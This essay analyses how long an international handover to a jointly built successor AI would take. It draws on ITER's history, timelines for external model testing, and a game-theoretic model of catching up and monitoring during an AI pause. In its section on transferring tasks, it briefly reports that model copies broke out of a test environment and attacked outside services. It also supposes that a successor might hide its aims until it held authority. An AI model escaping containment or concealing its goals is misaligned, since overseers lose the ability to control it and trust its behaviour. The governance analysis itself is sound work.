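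The way the members divided the work made all of this harder to fix. They supply most of ITER as finished components rather than money, and Physics Today's *ITER costs are pinned down with caveats* put those components at more than 80% of the total price. Europe makes five of the vessel's nine sections and South Korea makes the other four. The central organisation has to fit everything together, so a change to one part can force changes to parts that other members are already making. *Nuclear physics pull together for fusion* describes an almost endless back-and-forth between the organisation, the members and their suppliers, which had already cost tens of millions of euros. A management review in 2013 called the decision-making "ill-defined and poorly implemented". According to Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues*, the reviewers also found that leadership was weak and that central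 staff did not see their own success as dependent on that of the members' agencies.

Workers lowered the sixth of ITER's nine core modules into place in July 2026, almost six months ahead of the revised schedule, and the ITER Organization credited experience from the earlier lifts. They installed the seventh in November, and the last two should follow by the second quarter of 2027, according to Xinhua's *세계 최대 '인공태양' 건설 '착착'...내년 2분기 토카막 모듈 설치 완료 예정* (2026).

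ITER is too pessimistic a guide to how long the successor would take to build. Its magnets have a cold mass of more than 6,000 tonnes, against 370 tonnes for the record holder, and nobody had built anything like them before, but companies have already built dozens of large AI data centres. Engineers can also copy a finished model to another site without rebuilding it, and can fix many faults without touching the hardware.

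ITER was easier in other respects, because its members did not have to give up their own fusion research and had little reason to fear that a partner would hide a weapon in the parts it supplied. Russia has even kept its role despite EU sanctions, as Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reported. Rivals who had to rely on each other's chips, training data and code would check every delivery much more carefully. If one party supplied the chips and another the data, a late design change could also cause the kind of dispute that delayed ITER.

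Newer technology may overtake ITER before it is finished. The Congressional Research Service notes that some observers doubt ITER's future value because technical advances have already made some of its components outdated. In an industry survey, 70% of private fusion companies expected fusion to supply electricity to the grid by the end of 2035, four years before ITER is due to be fully operational. The companies have an interest in sounding optimistic, but a joint project with a fixed design still risks being outdated by the time it is complete, even in a field that moves far more slowly than AI.

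### Training and testing the successor

Training is one of the shorter stages. Epoch AI's work on lead times uses a two-month run as an example, and the parties would need extra weeks for trial runs and for the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. Three months is a reasonable minimum once the chips are running. More chips could shorten the run, but engineers would still have to find and fix faults as they appeared.

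Outside testers currently get about a month with a new model, and often less. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the published figures. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025 and worked actively on it for three of them, apparently the longest documented access for any recent model at the time. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days are appropriate for most systemic risks and test methods. *Frontier AI Auditing (2026)* confirms that outsiders rarely get a model more than a few weeks before launch.

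These periods reflect what companies allow, so they are a poor guide to how long thorough testing takes. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that short and limited access can make tests less rigorous. When METR assessed the risks from AI agents inside four leading companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the assessment window alone lasted a month.

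Since each party tests the successor separately, both would have to test again after any repair. If each round of testing took a month and the repairs between them took another, the whole process would take three months. The parties would also need proof that the model tested in the laboratory was the one they were about to deploy. Scher and Thiergart think that secure hardware nearly solves this in theory, but doubt that existing chips could withstand attacks by a determined state. There is also no reliable way yet to find out everything a model can do.

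### Transferring tasks and retiring national systems

Moving the software is unlikely to be the slowest part. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes how AI agents can already recreate complex programs, work that would take people weeks. The parties will spend most of this stage watching how the successor handles real work.

Simple statistics can show how long that might take. If serious failures happen at random at a constant rate, and observers see none in a period *t*, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/*t*. To rule out a rate of one failure a year or more with that confidence, they would have to watch a single copy for three years without seeing a failure. Watching 36 copies for a month would give them the same amount of experience.

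Testing more copies helps only if failures arise from ordinary work and occur independently in each copy. Some failures arise when copies work together, as when several instances of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and attacked outside services. Others might appear only during a military crisis, a change of government or another event that testers cannot stage convincingly. A successor with hidden aims might also behave well until it held real authority.

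If the parties transferred tasks in four batches, one after another, and monitored each for three months, the handover would take a year. Both figures are assumptions. Harmless office work might need less time, while command of military systems would surely need more.

Switching off the national systems takes little time. Scher and Thiergart list unplugging a data centre as a method available within a year, and inspectors could confirm it from the power supply and their knowledge of backup generators. Operators would first have to move any essential computing that shared the building.

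Making the shutdown permanent is harder. A government could keep a copy of a model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, and run the model again on other chips. The parties would therefore have to keep the chips under seal or hand them over to the successor. Scher and Thiergart estimate that making and installing tamper-proof boxes for the chips would take about a year. The parties would therefore have to begin well before this stage, and if they did, three months might be enough for the shutdown itself.

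### How much time AI could save

AI could speed up drafting, programming, test design and the analysis of inspection records. It has much less effect on construction, where crews wait for turbines and transformers. It also cannot consent on a legislature's behalf or speed up a year of observation. Epoch AI suggests that robots and AI-designed projects might shorten construction, but calls this very speculative.

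Suppose a programme would take *T* months without AI, and AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast. The new length is *T* × [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*]. If AI does 60% of a 36-month programme ten times faster, that part shrinks from 21.6 months to about 2.2. The other 14.4 months don't change, so the whole programme takes about 16.6 months. Even infinitely fast AI could not get the total below 14.4 months. If AI could do only 30% of the programme ten times faster, the total would be about 26.3 months.

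The formula assumes that the steps follow one another. If engineers write software while builders put up a data centre, and the building takes longer, finishing the software early does not bring the opening forward. The parties may also refuse some help from AI. For example, a government may not let its rival's AI write the tests for the successor, because it would then have to trust that AI, which the tests are meant to make unnecessary.

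A shorter handover gives AI less time to outgrow the agreement. If capabilities double every four months, they increase 18-fold on the chosen measure in 16.6 months and 512-fold in 36 months. However, AI that does a negotiator's or engineer's work ten times faster would probably also speed up AI research. If capabilities grew just 2.2 times as fast as before, they would increase as much in 16.6 months as they would have in 36 months at the original pace.

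### Estimated minimum times

The minimums in the table are estimates that assume strong political support and no failed checks. If inspection runs alongside construction, they add up to about 35 months with a converted data centre and 41 months with a new gigawatt site. Retraining the successor after a failed test could add six months.

| Stage | Limiting factor | Plausible minimum (estimate) | Basis |
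|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiate the design | Agreement between governments | 6 months | A guess; ITER took far longer |
| Ratify it | Votes at home | 2 months | The 1963 test-ban treaty; ITER took 11 months |
| Declare and inspect compute | Number of sites and access to them | 6 months | Calculation from known AI data centres |
| Build shared facilities | Power, construction and mutual trust | 6 months for a conversion, 12 for a new site | Commercial data centres |
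| Train the successor | Length of the training run | 3 months | Epoch AI's two-month illustration, plus later training |
| Test it | Separate tests by each party, repeated after repairs | 3 months | Current outside tests of about a month |
| Transfer tasks | Time to observe behaviour | 12 months | Assumed: four batches of three months |
| Retire national systems | Political consent and control of the chips | 3 months | Inference; assumes the chips are already under monitoring |

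## How long would each side have to answer a secret advance?

If the parties freeze their national systems during a three-year handover, either one has time to make a secret advance. The *response window* is the time the other party has to answer the advance before it becomes decisive.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model of an AI pause to calculate how long a country would have to answer a secret advance, and how that time changes as the pause goes on. In the main example, a country that is six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a rival that has halted. If it waits two years before cheating, it needs less than six months, even though neither country's declared systems have changed. Most of the inputs are assumptions, so the direction of the change is better supported than the specific figures.

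### How a follower catches up with a frozen leader

Gan measures capability on an index. At 0, AI can automate the engineering work in machine learning, and at 1 it surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader halts at 0 while the follower, slightly below it, carries on. Each month the follower's capability rises by

*a* + δ*G*

Here *a* is progress from the follower's own research, *G* is the gap between the two countries, and δ is the share of that gap that the follower closes each month through *diffusion*, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion can mean reading published methods, training on the outputs of the leader's models or stealing secrets. In the full model, *a* grows over time and equals *a*₀ · e^(γ*t*) · φ, where *a*₀ is the follower's initial research speed with AI at level 0, γ is the monthly growth rate of its research capacity, *t* is time in months,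 and φ is the boost that researchers get from their own AI. φ rises tenfold as that AI goes from 0 to 1 on the index.

If *a* is constant, there is a simple formula. After the halt the gap shrinks by *a* + δ*G* a month. Solving for the moment when it reaches zero gives the *catch-up time*, the time a party that is behind needs to reach the capability of a leader that has halted:

*T*\* = ln(1 + *u*)/δ, where *u* = δ*G*₀/*a*

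*G*₀ is the gap at the moment of the halt, and ln is the natural logarithm. The ratio *u* compares diffusion with the follower's own research at that moment.

The *raw lead* is the number of months the follower would need to catch up at its initial speed, or *G*₀/(*a* + δ*G*₀). Suppose the initial gap (*G*₀) is 29.4 points, the follower's own research (*a*) adds one point a month, and diffusion closes 13.25% (δ) of the remaining gap each month. At first diffusion adds 3.9 points a month, so the follower gains 4.9 points a month and would catch up in six months at that speed. But the leader has stopped producing new ideas to copy, so diffusion slows as the gap closes. After six months about nine points remain, and diffusion adds only 1.2 points a month. The follower needs 12 months to catch up, twice the raw lead.

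Gan's model assumes the 12 months rather than deriving them. The figure comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), which puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan then calculated how much diffusion would make both estimates true. With a constant *a*, diffusion would have to supply 94% of the follower's initial progress if the raw lead is four months, 80% if it is six and 58% if it is eight. In the full model, the share is 81% with a six-month lead, but nobody has measured it directly.

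### Why the window shrinks while the gap stays the same

Gan assumes that installed compute doubles every six months throughout the pause. Companies stop using it to build stronger models but still use it to serve customers and do safety research. Research capacity grows with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year.

A secret programme that starts one year into the pause therefore has twice the research capacity to close the same gap, and one that starts after two years has four times the capacity. The catch-up time falls from 12 months to 8.61 months for a start after one year and 5.74 months for a start after two. Each doubling cuts the time by less than half because diffusion depends on the gap and doesn't speed up with more chips.

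Inspectors who compared the two countries' declared systems would see no change. A fixed deadline for detecting breaches would also become too long. Inspectors who took ten months to find a breach would be in time if it began at the start of the pause, but more than a month too late if it began a year in.

If compute stopped growing when the pause began, Gan's parameters would give a catch-up time of about 15 months, whether the follower cheated on the first day or in the third year. This calculation is not in the paper. It implies that the window shrinks because chips keep piling up, which governments could decide to prevent. *AI breakout time*, a proposal for an enforceable pause, would begin with the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used to make advanced chips. Only one company makes them, and each costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Strict oversight of that company, or a total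 halt to production, could hold back the whole supply chain.

In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree to slow AI down. They let compute grow but try to suppress algorithmic progress. In an online discussion of the scenario, one commenter preferred to restrict the supply of compute heavily and accept some algorithmic progress, which might gain 15 to 30 years in many circumstances. Another feared that researchers would find a learning algorithm so efficient that it could produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. That would shorten the time available to respond even if nobody installed another chip.

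### What it costs to deter cheating

Whether a country uses its chance to catch up depends on what it expects to gain. Gan models this as a game with a single round of decisions. The leader proposes a level of monitoring. If the follower refuses, both race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring, and each then chooses whether to pause or to advance in secret. A country that discovers a breach in time can restart its own programme or keep waiting.

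Each country gets one of four payoffs:

| Outcome for the country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation: both countries pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Breakout: it advances and the rival does not respond | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Contested race: both advance | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Waiting: it pauses while the rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Survival is worth 1 to each country and full strategic control is worth another 4. If neither breaks out, each has half the control, so its outcome is worth 3. The first number in each calculation is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, which is 90% if nobody advances, 80% if one country does and 60% if both do. The number at the end is the cost, 0.8 for developing AI and 0.2 for pausing. Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma, because each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, yet both prefer a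 mutual pause to a race.

Let *m* be the rate at which monitoring would uncover a breach, in findings per month, and *w* the response window in months. The chance of a finding within the window is 1 − e^(−*mw*). A cheat who is found out in time gets 1.0, because the rival restarts and the two race, while a cheat who escapes gets 3.2. Honouring the agreement pays 2.5. Cheating is not worthwhile as long as *m* is at least ξ/*w*, where

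ξ = ln[(3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)] ≈ 0.383

The letter ξ (xi) stands for the temptation to break out. A shorter window needs more monitoring, in exact proportion.

There is also a limit to how much monitoring the countries will accept, because cooperation is worth 1.5 more than a race and monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27 times *m*. The limit is 1.5/27, or about 0.0556 findings per month. The monitoring needed reaches that limit when the window is 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls below the critical window 18.9 months into the pause.

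| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (findings per month) | Value of cooperation after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.491 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

At 24 months, inspectors could still deter cheating, but cooperation would be worth less than the 1.0 that each country gets from racing. Even before month 18.9, when cooperation can last, mutual racing is also an equilibrium, so two countries that expect each other to cheat would both be right to race.

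The monitoring in this example is weak. At the start of the pause, it would catch a cheat within the window only 32% of the time, and the average wait for a finding would be about 31 months. That is enough to make cheating not worth the risk, but governments might well demand more, because a country that cheated anyway would probably succeed. To catch 90% of breaches in time at the start, they would need about 0.19 findings per month, roughly three and a half times as much as they would pay for in the example.

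### What moves the date

Gan changes the inputs one at a time. The figures below are the last month of the pause in which cooperation can be sustained.

| Change to the main example | Last month |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
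| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind | Never possible |
| Countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

Cheaper monitoring helps most. Halving its cost shortens the critical window to 3.45 months. The model stops applying at month 31.8, because a new breach after that could not succeed before the 36-month pause ends.

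Matched safety research shortens the critical window by changing the payoffs. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, this research cuts the risk of a catastrophe by 32%. Applying the same cut to the game lowers the risk under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%. Cooperation is then worth 2.6, so cheating is less tempting and both countries will spend more to prevent it. The critical window falls to 5.44 months. The benefit disappears if verifying the safety research adds more than 27% to the cost of monitoring.

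When Gan doubles the length of takeoff, Gan refits the model so that the follower still starts six months behind and still needs 12 months to catch up. The finding on takeoff therefore does not mean that faster AI progress is harmless. If a faster takeoff also let followers catch up sooner, the date would move. Faster growth in compute has a large effect, as the table shows.

Near equals have much less time to answer a secret advance. A follower with little compute relies on diffusion, which weakens as it approaches the leader. If it has as much compute as the leader, it can rely on its own research instead and catch up in 4.4 months rather than 12. Deterring a near equal therefore takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much as usual, an agreement between two near equals could at least begin.

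If the countries also have equal capability, a country that cheats is ahead from the first day, so no amount of monitoring deters cheating if any lead is enough to win. If winning takes a lead equivalent to 12 months of full-speed progress, cooperation can last until month 12.4, but if six months' worth is enough, cooperation can't start.

Better security can lengthen the window. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion raises the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and slowing the follower's own research by a quarter raises it to 13.5. Gan also uses the model to compare rules that slow AI instead of stopping it.

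### How much the result depends on its assumptions

Gan acknowledges that no evidence supports the payoffs, and the dates are sensitive to them. If the leader could expect 55% of the control in a contested race instead of half, the follower would have less to gain from cooperating, and the last month would move from 18.9 to 10.8. At 60%, it would be 2.9. A small fall in the value of cooperation has an even larger effect. If cooperation were worth 2.2 instead of 2.5, the same formulas would give a critical window of about 13.6 months, longer than the follower's catch-up time on the first day, so no agreement would be possible.

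The model's own simulation gives reason to doubt another of Gan's assumptions, that overtaking the frozen leader is decisive in itself. A follower that cheats from the first day passes the leader's frozen level, but then has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace at the same capability. The leader still completes takeoff first, in month 39.6, even if it waits out the whole 36-month pause before restarting. If victory goes to whoever completes takeoff first, the follower gains little by cheating. The 18.9-month limit matters if a temporary lead is enough to do lasting damage, for example through a cyberattack that disables the rival's data centres.

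The leader can cheat too. The main example fixes the follower's time to respond to a secret advance by the leader at 12 months, although the leader's compute is also growing. If this window shrinks as well, and 12 months' worth of full-speed progress would give the leader a decisive advantage, cooperation can last only until month 12.4. If the leader would have to complete the whole takeoff to gain that advantage, the limit stays at month 18.9.

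The catastrophe risks in the game are much lower than in Gan's simulation of a pause, where a race carries an 80% risk and cooperation throughout a 36-month pause carries 2.3%. Because a race in that simulation would probably end in disaster, a leader that discovered a breach early would rather keep waiting than join one. The follower knows this, so the threat to restart doesn't deter it. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race would be safe enough to make the threat credible. But the window keeps shrinking, and by month 10.4 the necessary monitoring is too expensive, so cooperation is possible only between those two dates.

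A less dangerous scenario does not sustain cooperation either. If full-speed development carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the threat to restart is credible from the start, but the countries have less reason to pause. Cooperation can then last only until month 0.1, or month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much. The simulated benefits of pausing also depend on the assumption that once one country completes takeoff, the other's AI is no longer a danger. Under that assumption, a 24-month mutual pause leaves a 7% risk of catastrophe, compared with 79% if both countries' takeoffs run to completion.

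In the model, the follower secretly resumes its entire normal research programme. This is probably too pessimistic, because inspectors would be very unlikely to miss that many chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the United States and China could trace 98.5% of existing chips. The project also estimates that a secret programme using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

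Catching up with a frozen rival is easier than that. With 1.5% of its normal compute, Gan's follower would have about 12% of its normal research capacity, because capacity grows with the square root of compute. By the model's equations, it would need about 24 months to catch up if it began at the start of the pause and about 16 months if it began two years later, compared with 12 months and under six at normal compute. This assumes that the hidden programme picks up knowledge from the leader as easily as an open one would, and that its chip stock grows as fast as everyone else's. If the hidden stock stayed constant, the follower would need about 33 months.

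In Gan's game, monitoring never raises a false alarm and requires only money and staff. Real governments also worry about what inspectors might learn. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Gan cites, argue that arms control is so rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger a country's security. Gan also models only one round. Repeated rounds might make cooperation easier, because a country that cheated would lose the benefits of later ones.

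### From a pause to a 36-month handover

The catch-up formula applies to a handover as long as the national systems are frozen and one party is ahead. Suppose the freeze begins on the first day of a 36-month handover and all of Gan's inputs hold. Under the shortest schedule estimated earlier, the 18.9-month limit would expire while the parties were still testing the successor, before they had transferred any tasks. If the freeze began only when the treaty came into force, about eight months in, the limit would expire about seven months into the year set aside for transferring tasks. In both cases, the hardest steps would still be ahead.

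Gan's equations give a catch-up time of about 3.5 months by month 36 of a freeze. Deterrence would then take about twice as much monitoring as the parties would pay for. Halving the cost of monitoring would be just about enough, since the critical window would then be 3.45 months. But if the leader's ability to break out also grew with its compute, halving the cost would be enough only until around month 26.

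A handover gives the parties a way to stop the window from shrinking, which an ordinary pause may not, because they need new chips for the successor anyway. If every new chip went to jointly monitored data centres, the national programmes' compute would stay constant, and the catch-up time would remain at about 15 months unless algorithms improved or one side seized the shared chips. The parties would have to control chip production from the first day of the freeze, while the inspectors were still counting the existing stock.

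But jointly developing the successor would teach engineers from both countries the same methods, which the follower could apply at home. If the successor became more capable than the leader's frozen system, the follower would have more to copy than in Gan's model, where diffusion stops once the follower catches up with the leader. The handover would gradually make the two sides near equals, and in the model near equals have the least time to respond.

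The value of cooperating would also depend on the successor. Gan's countries can expect to resume development with half the control each, whereas parties to a handover give up their own systems permanently. A government that distrusted the successor would value cooperation less, and in the example a fall in that value from 2.5 to 2.2 is enough to rule out an agreement. A trusted successor that ran most of the world's chips, as Consensus-1 does in *AI 2027*, would have the opposite effect, because cheating would be less likely to succeed.

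Restarting is the hardest part of the model to apply to a handover. In the main example, a country can resume at full speed on the day it learns of a breach. In a handover, its chips, staff and essential tasks would be moving to the successor, so restarting would take longer with each stage. A two-month delay brings the limit forward from month 18.9 to month 10.9. The parties could prepare a quicker response. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes one in which they would destroy the compute built since the deal. To make this possible, they would give each other control of kill switches or site new data centres in third countries. Destroying the compute would remove the extra chips that make a late breach so fast, but the innocent party would lose its new chips too.

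In Gan's simulation, the leading country can ignore a breach of an ordinary pause for three years and still win, because both countries resume development when the pause ends. A handover ends with both national systems switched off, so a country that discovered a breach after that point would have no system of its own to restart, and its safety would depend on what the successor did.

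## How should stage lengths depend on the speed of progress?

Each stage of a handover must last long enough for the parties to finish its checks, but end before AI progress undermines the terms they agreed to at its start. Faster progress brings that deadline closer but does little to shorten the checks, so above a certain speed no stage length meets both requirements.

If a stage lasts *L* months, the requirements are

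*C* ≤ *L* ≤ the smallest of *kD*, *w* − *R* and *s*/*v*

- *C* is the time the checks take, about three months for testing the successor on the earlier estimate.
- *D* is the doubling time and *k* is the number of doublings the parties allowed for when they planned the stage, so *kD* is the time until growth exceeds the plan.
- *w* is the response window and *R* is the time a party needs to restart its own AI programme.
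- *s* is the largest shift in power the agreement can survive, and *v* is the shift per month.

This formula combines the dangers described so far with a result from bargaining theory, and no treaty contains it. There are measurements of *D* and rough estimates of *C*, but the other quantities are assumptions or model outputs.

### How much growth and secrecy a stage can tolerate

The growth allowance *k* depends on what the parties have tested. If they have shown that the successor could still do its job after the national systems became four times as capable on the chosen measure, they can tolerate two doublings. Nobody has shown that two is the right number, and two doublings may be too small a change to measure. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon spans about 3.7 doublings, so inspectors relying on time horizons could not tell whether growth had used up the allowance.

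A party could begin a secret advance just after one check and stay hidden until the next, so the stage and the restart together must fit inside the response window. Under Gan's catch-up times, the window shrinks as a freeze goes on, so later stages would have to be shorter. If each stage lasted as long as the window at its start, and restarting took no time, five stages of roughly 12, 8.6, 6.5, 5 and 4 months would fill a three-year handover. If restarting took two months, a stage that began after about month 28 would be too short for a three-month check.

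Continuous monitoring would relax this limit, since inspectors might find a breach in the middle of a stage, but it would not address growth that both sides can see.

### Why rapid shifts in power make promises hard to believe

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so both would normally prefer some bargain to fighting. As Fearon showed in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), states may fight anyway, even if they know each other's strength and motives perfectly. A state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself to today's terms, because nobody will be able to enforce them once it is strong. The declining state therefore attacks while its chances are still good, less because it fears a future attack than because it fears the peace it would have to accept later.

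Fearon's example is 1914, when German leaders were alarmed by the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans to avoid a preventive attack, but the promise would obviously have been unenforceable. Fearon claims only that this problem made Berlin much more willing to risk war, not that it caused the First World War by itself.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, reduced this and several related cases to one inequality. Two states divide a benefit worth 1 in every period. The next period's benefit is worth δ today, where δ is slightly less than 1, so the whole stream is worth *B* = 1/(1 − δ). *M*₁(*t*) and *M*₂(*t*) are the payoffs the two states could secure by using force at time *t*. Suppose state 1 is growing stronger.

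1. To keep state 2 from using force now, state 1 must offer it at least *M*₂(*t*).
2. In the current period, state 1 can give up the whole benefit, worth 1.
3. From the next period on, state 1 could secure *M*₁(*t*+1) for itself, so it can credibly promise state 2 only the remainder, *B* − *M*₁(*t*+1).
4. State 2 therefore prefers to fight if *M*₂(*t*) > 1 + δ[*B* − *M*₁(*t*+1)].

Rearranging the last line gives Powell's condition for a breakdown:

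δ*M*₁(*t*+1) − *M*₁(*t*) > *B* − [*M*₁(*t*) + *M*₂(*t*)]

The left side measures how far power shifts in one period, and the right side is what the two states gain by agreeing instead of each taking what it can. Powell applies the same reasoning to coups and civil wars, so it is reasonable to extend it to a government that leaves a handover and goes back to racing.

If both states are patient, the condition becomes Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*, where Δ is the rise in state 1's chance of winning and *d* is the fraction of the benefits that fighting destroys. The largest shift the agreement can survive, *s* in the formula for stage length, is therefore *d*/(1 − *d*). If fighting destroys a fifth of the benefits, *s* is 25 percentage points. A stage could then last 12.5 months if power shifts by two points a month, or five months if it shifts by five points a month. These speeds are invented, because nobody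 knows how many points of power shift a doubling of AI capability would cause.

Less destructive ways of fighting make agreements more fragile. A covert attack that disabled a rival's data centres might destroy only 5% of the benefits, so *s* would be about five points. Fearon and Powell also show that an advantage in striking first can break a bargain, because a state that keeps talking gives the other side the chance to strike first. If striking first instead of second raises a state's chance of winning by more than *d*/(1 − *d*), no division of the benefits is safe from attack by patient states.

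*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence. It estimates that a country that built superintelligence alone would be more than 50% likely to gain a decisive advantage, after which no one could hold it to earlier promises. By Powell's formula, a jump from an even chance of winning to certainty would break an agreement unless fighting would destroy at least a third of the benefits. A nuclear war might well destroy more than that, but sabotage probably would not.

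Short stages help with this problem only if the parties can change what happens after each one, by slowing the stronger side's AI, compensating the weaker side or moving the source of the advantage into shared hands. Suppose one side's chance of winning will rise by 5 percentage points in each of ten stages. Every stage passes a 25-point test. But if the other side can see all ten rises coming and cannot stop them, it will compare its position today with one that is 50 points worse, and the agreement will fail at the start.

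Fearon notes that a rising state may have an incentive to give away some of its new strength to avoid a preventive attack. In European balance-of-power politics, a state that gained territory was expected to let others make compensating gains. The equivalent in a handover would be for the stronger side to move more of its chips to the successor early.

### Splitting the handover into small steps

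In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling recommended dividing agreements into small steps. For example, if two parties have each promised a large donation to charity and neither wants to pay first, they can take turns paying small instalments, so that neither risks more than one instalment at a time.

Bargaining theory supports the advice, with a condition. In a later model by Fearon, which Powell explains, two states bargain over territory that is a source of military power. The states never fight, even though each concession makes the next demand harder to resist, as long as a small transfer of land changes the odds of winning only slightly. Each demand leaves the weaker state indifferent between accepting it and going to war. Power shifts only when land changes hands, so the states control the pace of the shift as well as its direction.

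The parties to a handover can make some changes in small steps, such as exchanging chips in small lots, as the two countries do in *AI 2027* when they upgrade their data centres in parallel. But they can't control capability growth in their national systems this way unless the agreement restrains it. Small steps therefore work well for transferring authority but poorly for managing progress that continues regardless of them.

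The condition also fails if a single step shifts a lot of power. Powell's example is a mountain pass or river crossing that gives whoever holds it a military advantage. If fighting destroys a fraction *d* of the benefits, a sudden shift in power of at least *d*/(1 − *d*) is enough to cause war between patient states. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it feared Stalin would use them to press for more, and the Winter War followed. In a handover, such a step might be transferring command of nuclear forces or the last usable copy of a national system's weights. The parties should look for ways to divide such steps further or to take them simultaneously.

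Starting small also makes sense because the parties may not know each other's intentions. In papers on "starting small" from 1999 and 2002, the economist Joel Watson modelled partners who begin with low stakes and raise them gradually. Trustworthy partners who start small enough can reach full cooperation even if they were very suspicious at first, because opportunists reveal themselves while little is at stake.

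The stakes must not grow too fast, though. If an opportunist's gain from betrayal grows faster than the opportunist discounts the future, the opportunist does better by behaving well and waiting. AI progress could create this problem even when the parties add responsibilities slowly. If the value of controlling the successor doubled every four months, a government's good behaviour in the first year would be weak evidence of how it would behave in the third.

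The appendix to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sketches a path with a small first step, a joint declaration by the United States and China. The two countries would rule out certain uses of AI and promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, banks or elections. Other states would join later. The appendix presents this as one hypothetical route and does not recommend it. Making a declaration requires little of either country, so it is a weak test of trustworthiness.

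Small steps limit what a party can gain by defecting, though the main objection to them is that each check gives it another occasion to do so. A government that cheats halfway through ten equal steps gains only a tenth of the prize and loses the benefit of the remaining steps. The temptation is greatest at the end, when cheating no longer sacrifices future cooperation, so the last step should be among the smallest. In the plan described earlier, the last step is retiring the national systems, which is one of the largest.

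Adding checks causes problems for honest parties. If each check has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23% over five stages and 46% over twelve. Twelve three-month checks would also take up an entire three-year handover. The parties should therefore split only the dangerous steps into many small stages.

### A worked example

Suppose the parties tolerate two doublings per stage and need three months for checks. The table shows the longest stage they could allow, first considering growth alone and then also allowing for a response window. It assumes that restarting takes no time and omits the limit set by shifts in power, for which there are no usable figures. All the inputs are illustrative.

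| Doubling time | Limit from growth alone | With a 12-month response window | With a 6-month response window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 24 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 7 months | 14 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 4 months | 8 months | 8 months | 6 months |
| 2 months | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| 1.5 months | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| 1 month | 2 months, too short for the checks | None | None |

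The length of a stage depends on the response window when progress is slow and on capability growth when progress is fast. In the slow case, a longer doubling time makes no difference. The window is fixed in the table for simplicity, but faster progress would probably shorten it too.

At a four-month doubling time, which is close to current measurements for coding, the parties would need at least five stages in three years. The year set aside earlier for transferring tasks would be too long for one stage, but its four three-month batches could each be a stage. A new gigawatt data centre would be harder to fit in, because it takes at least a year to build and the parties can't test anything in a half-finished building. Converting an existing building might take six months, which would fit within a stage.

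Once the doubling time falls below 1.5 months, shortening the stages no longer helps. In general, the shortest workable doubling time is *C*/*k*, where *C* is the time a check takes and *k* is the number of doublings the parties tolerate between checks. This leaves them three options. They could tolerate three doublings, which would lower the threshold to one month but allow eightfold growth between checks. They could halve the time a check takes to six weeks, which would lower the threshold to about three weeks, but if AI made faster checks possible, it would probably be speeding up AI research as well. Or they could slow progress itself.

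When progress accelerates, the parties reach this point without warning. On the accelerating path described earlier, the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. If each stage covered two doublings, the first five would last 7.6, 6.2, 5.0, 4.0 and 3.3 months. The sixth would begin in month 26 and last less than 2.7 months, which is too short for the checks. A treaty that began with comfortable stages of nearly eight months would become unworkable in its third year, just when the parties might be handing over their most important systems.

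### Should a date, a capability level or evidence of safety end a stage?

Fixed dates have the most precedent in arms control. The 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons had a 15-year term with a possible five-year extension, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, was to run for a minimum of about 14 years. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compares conditions for relaxing a cap on training compute. Dates score well for precedent and are trivial to verify, but score badly for accuracy because time can pass without anyone reducing the risk. Developers who expect a limit to expire can also use the time to prepare to race.

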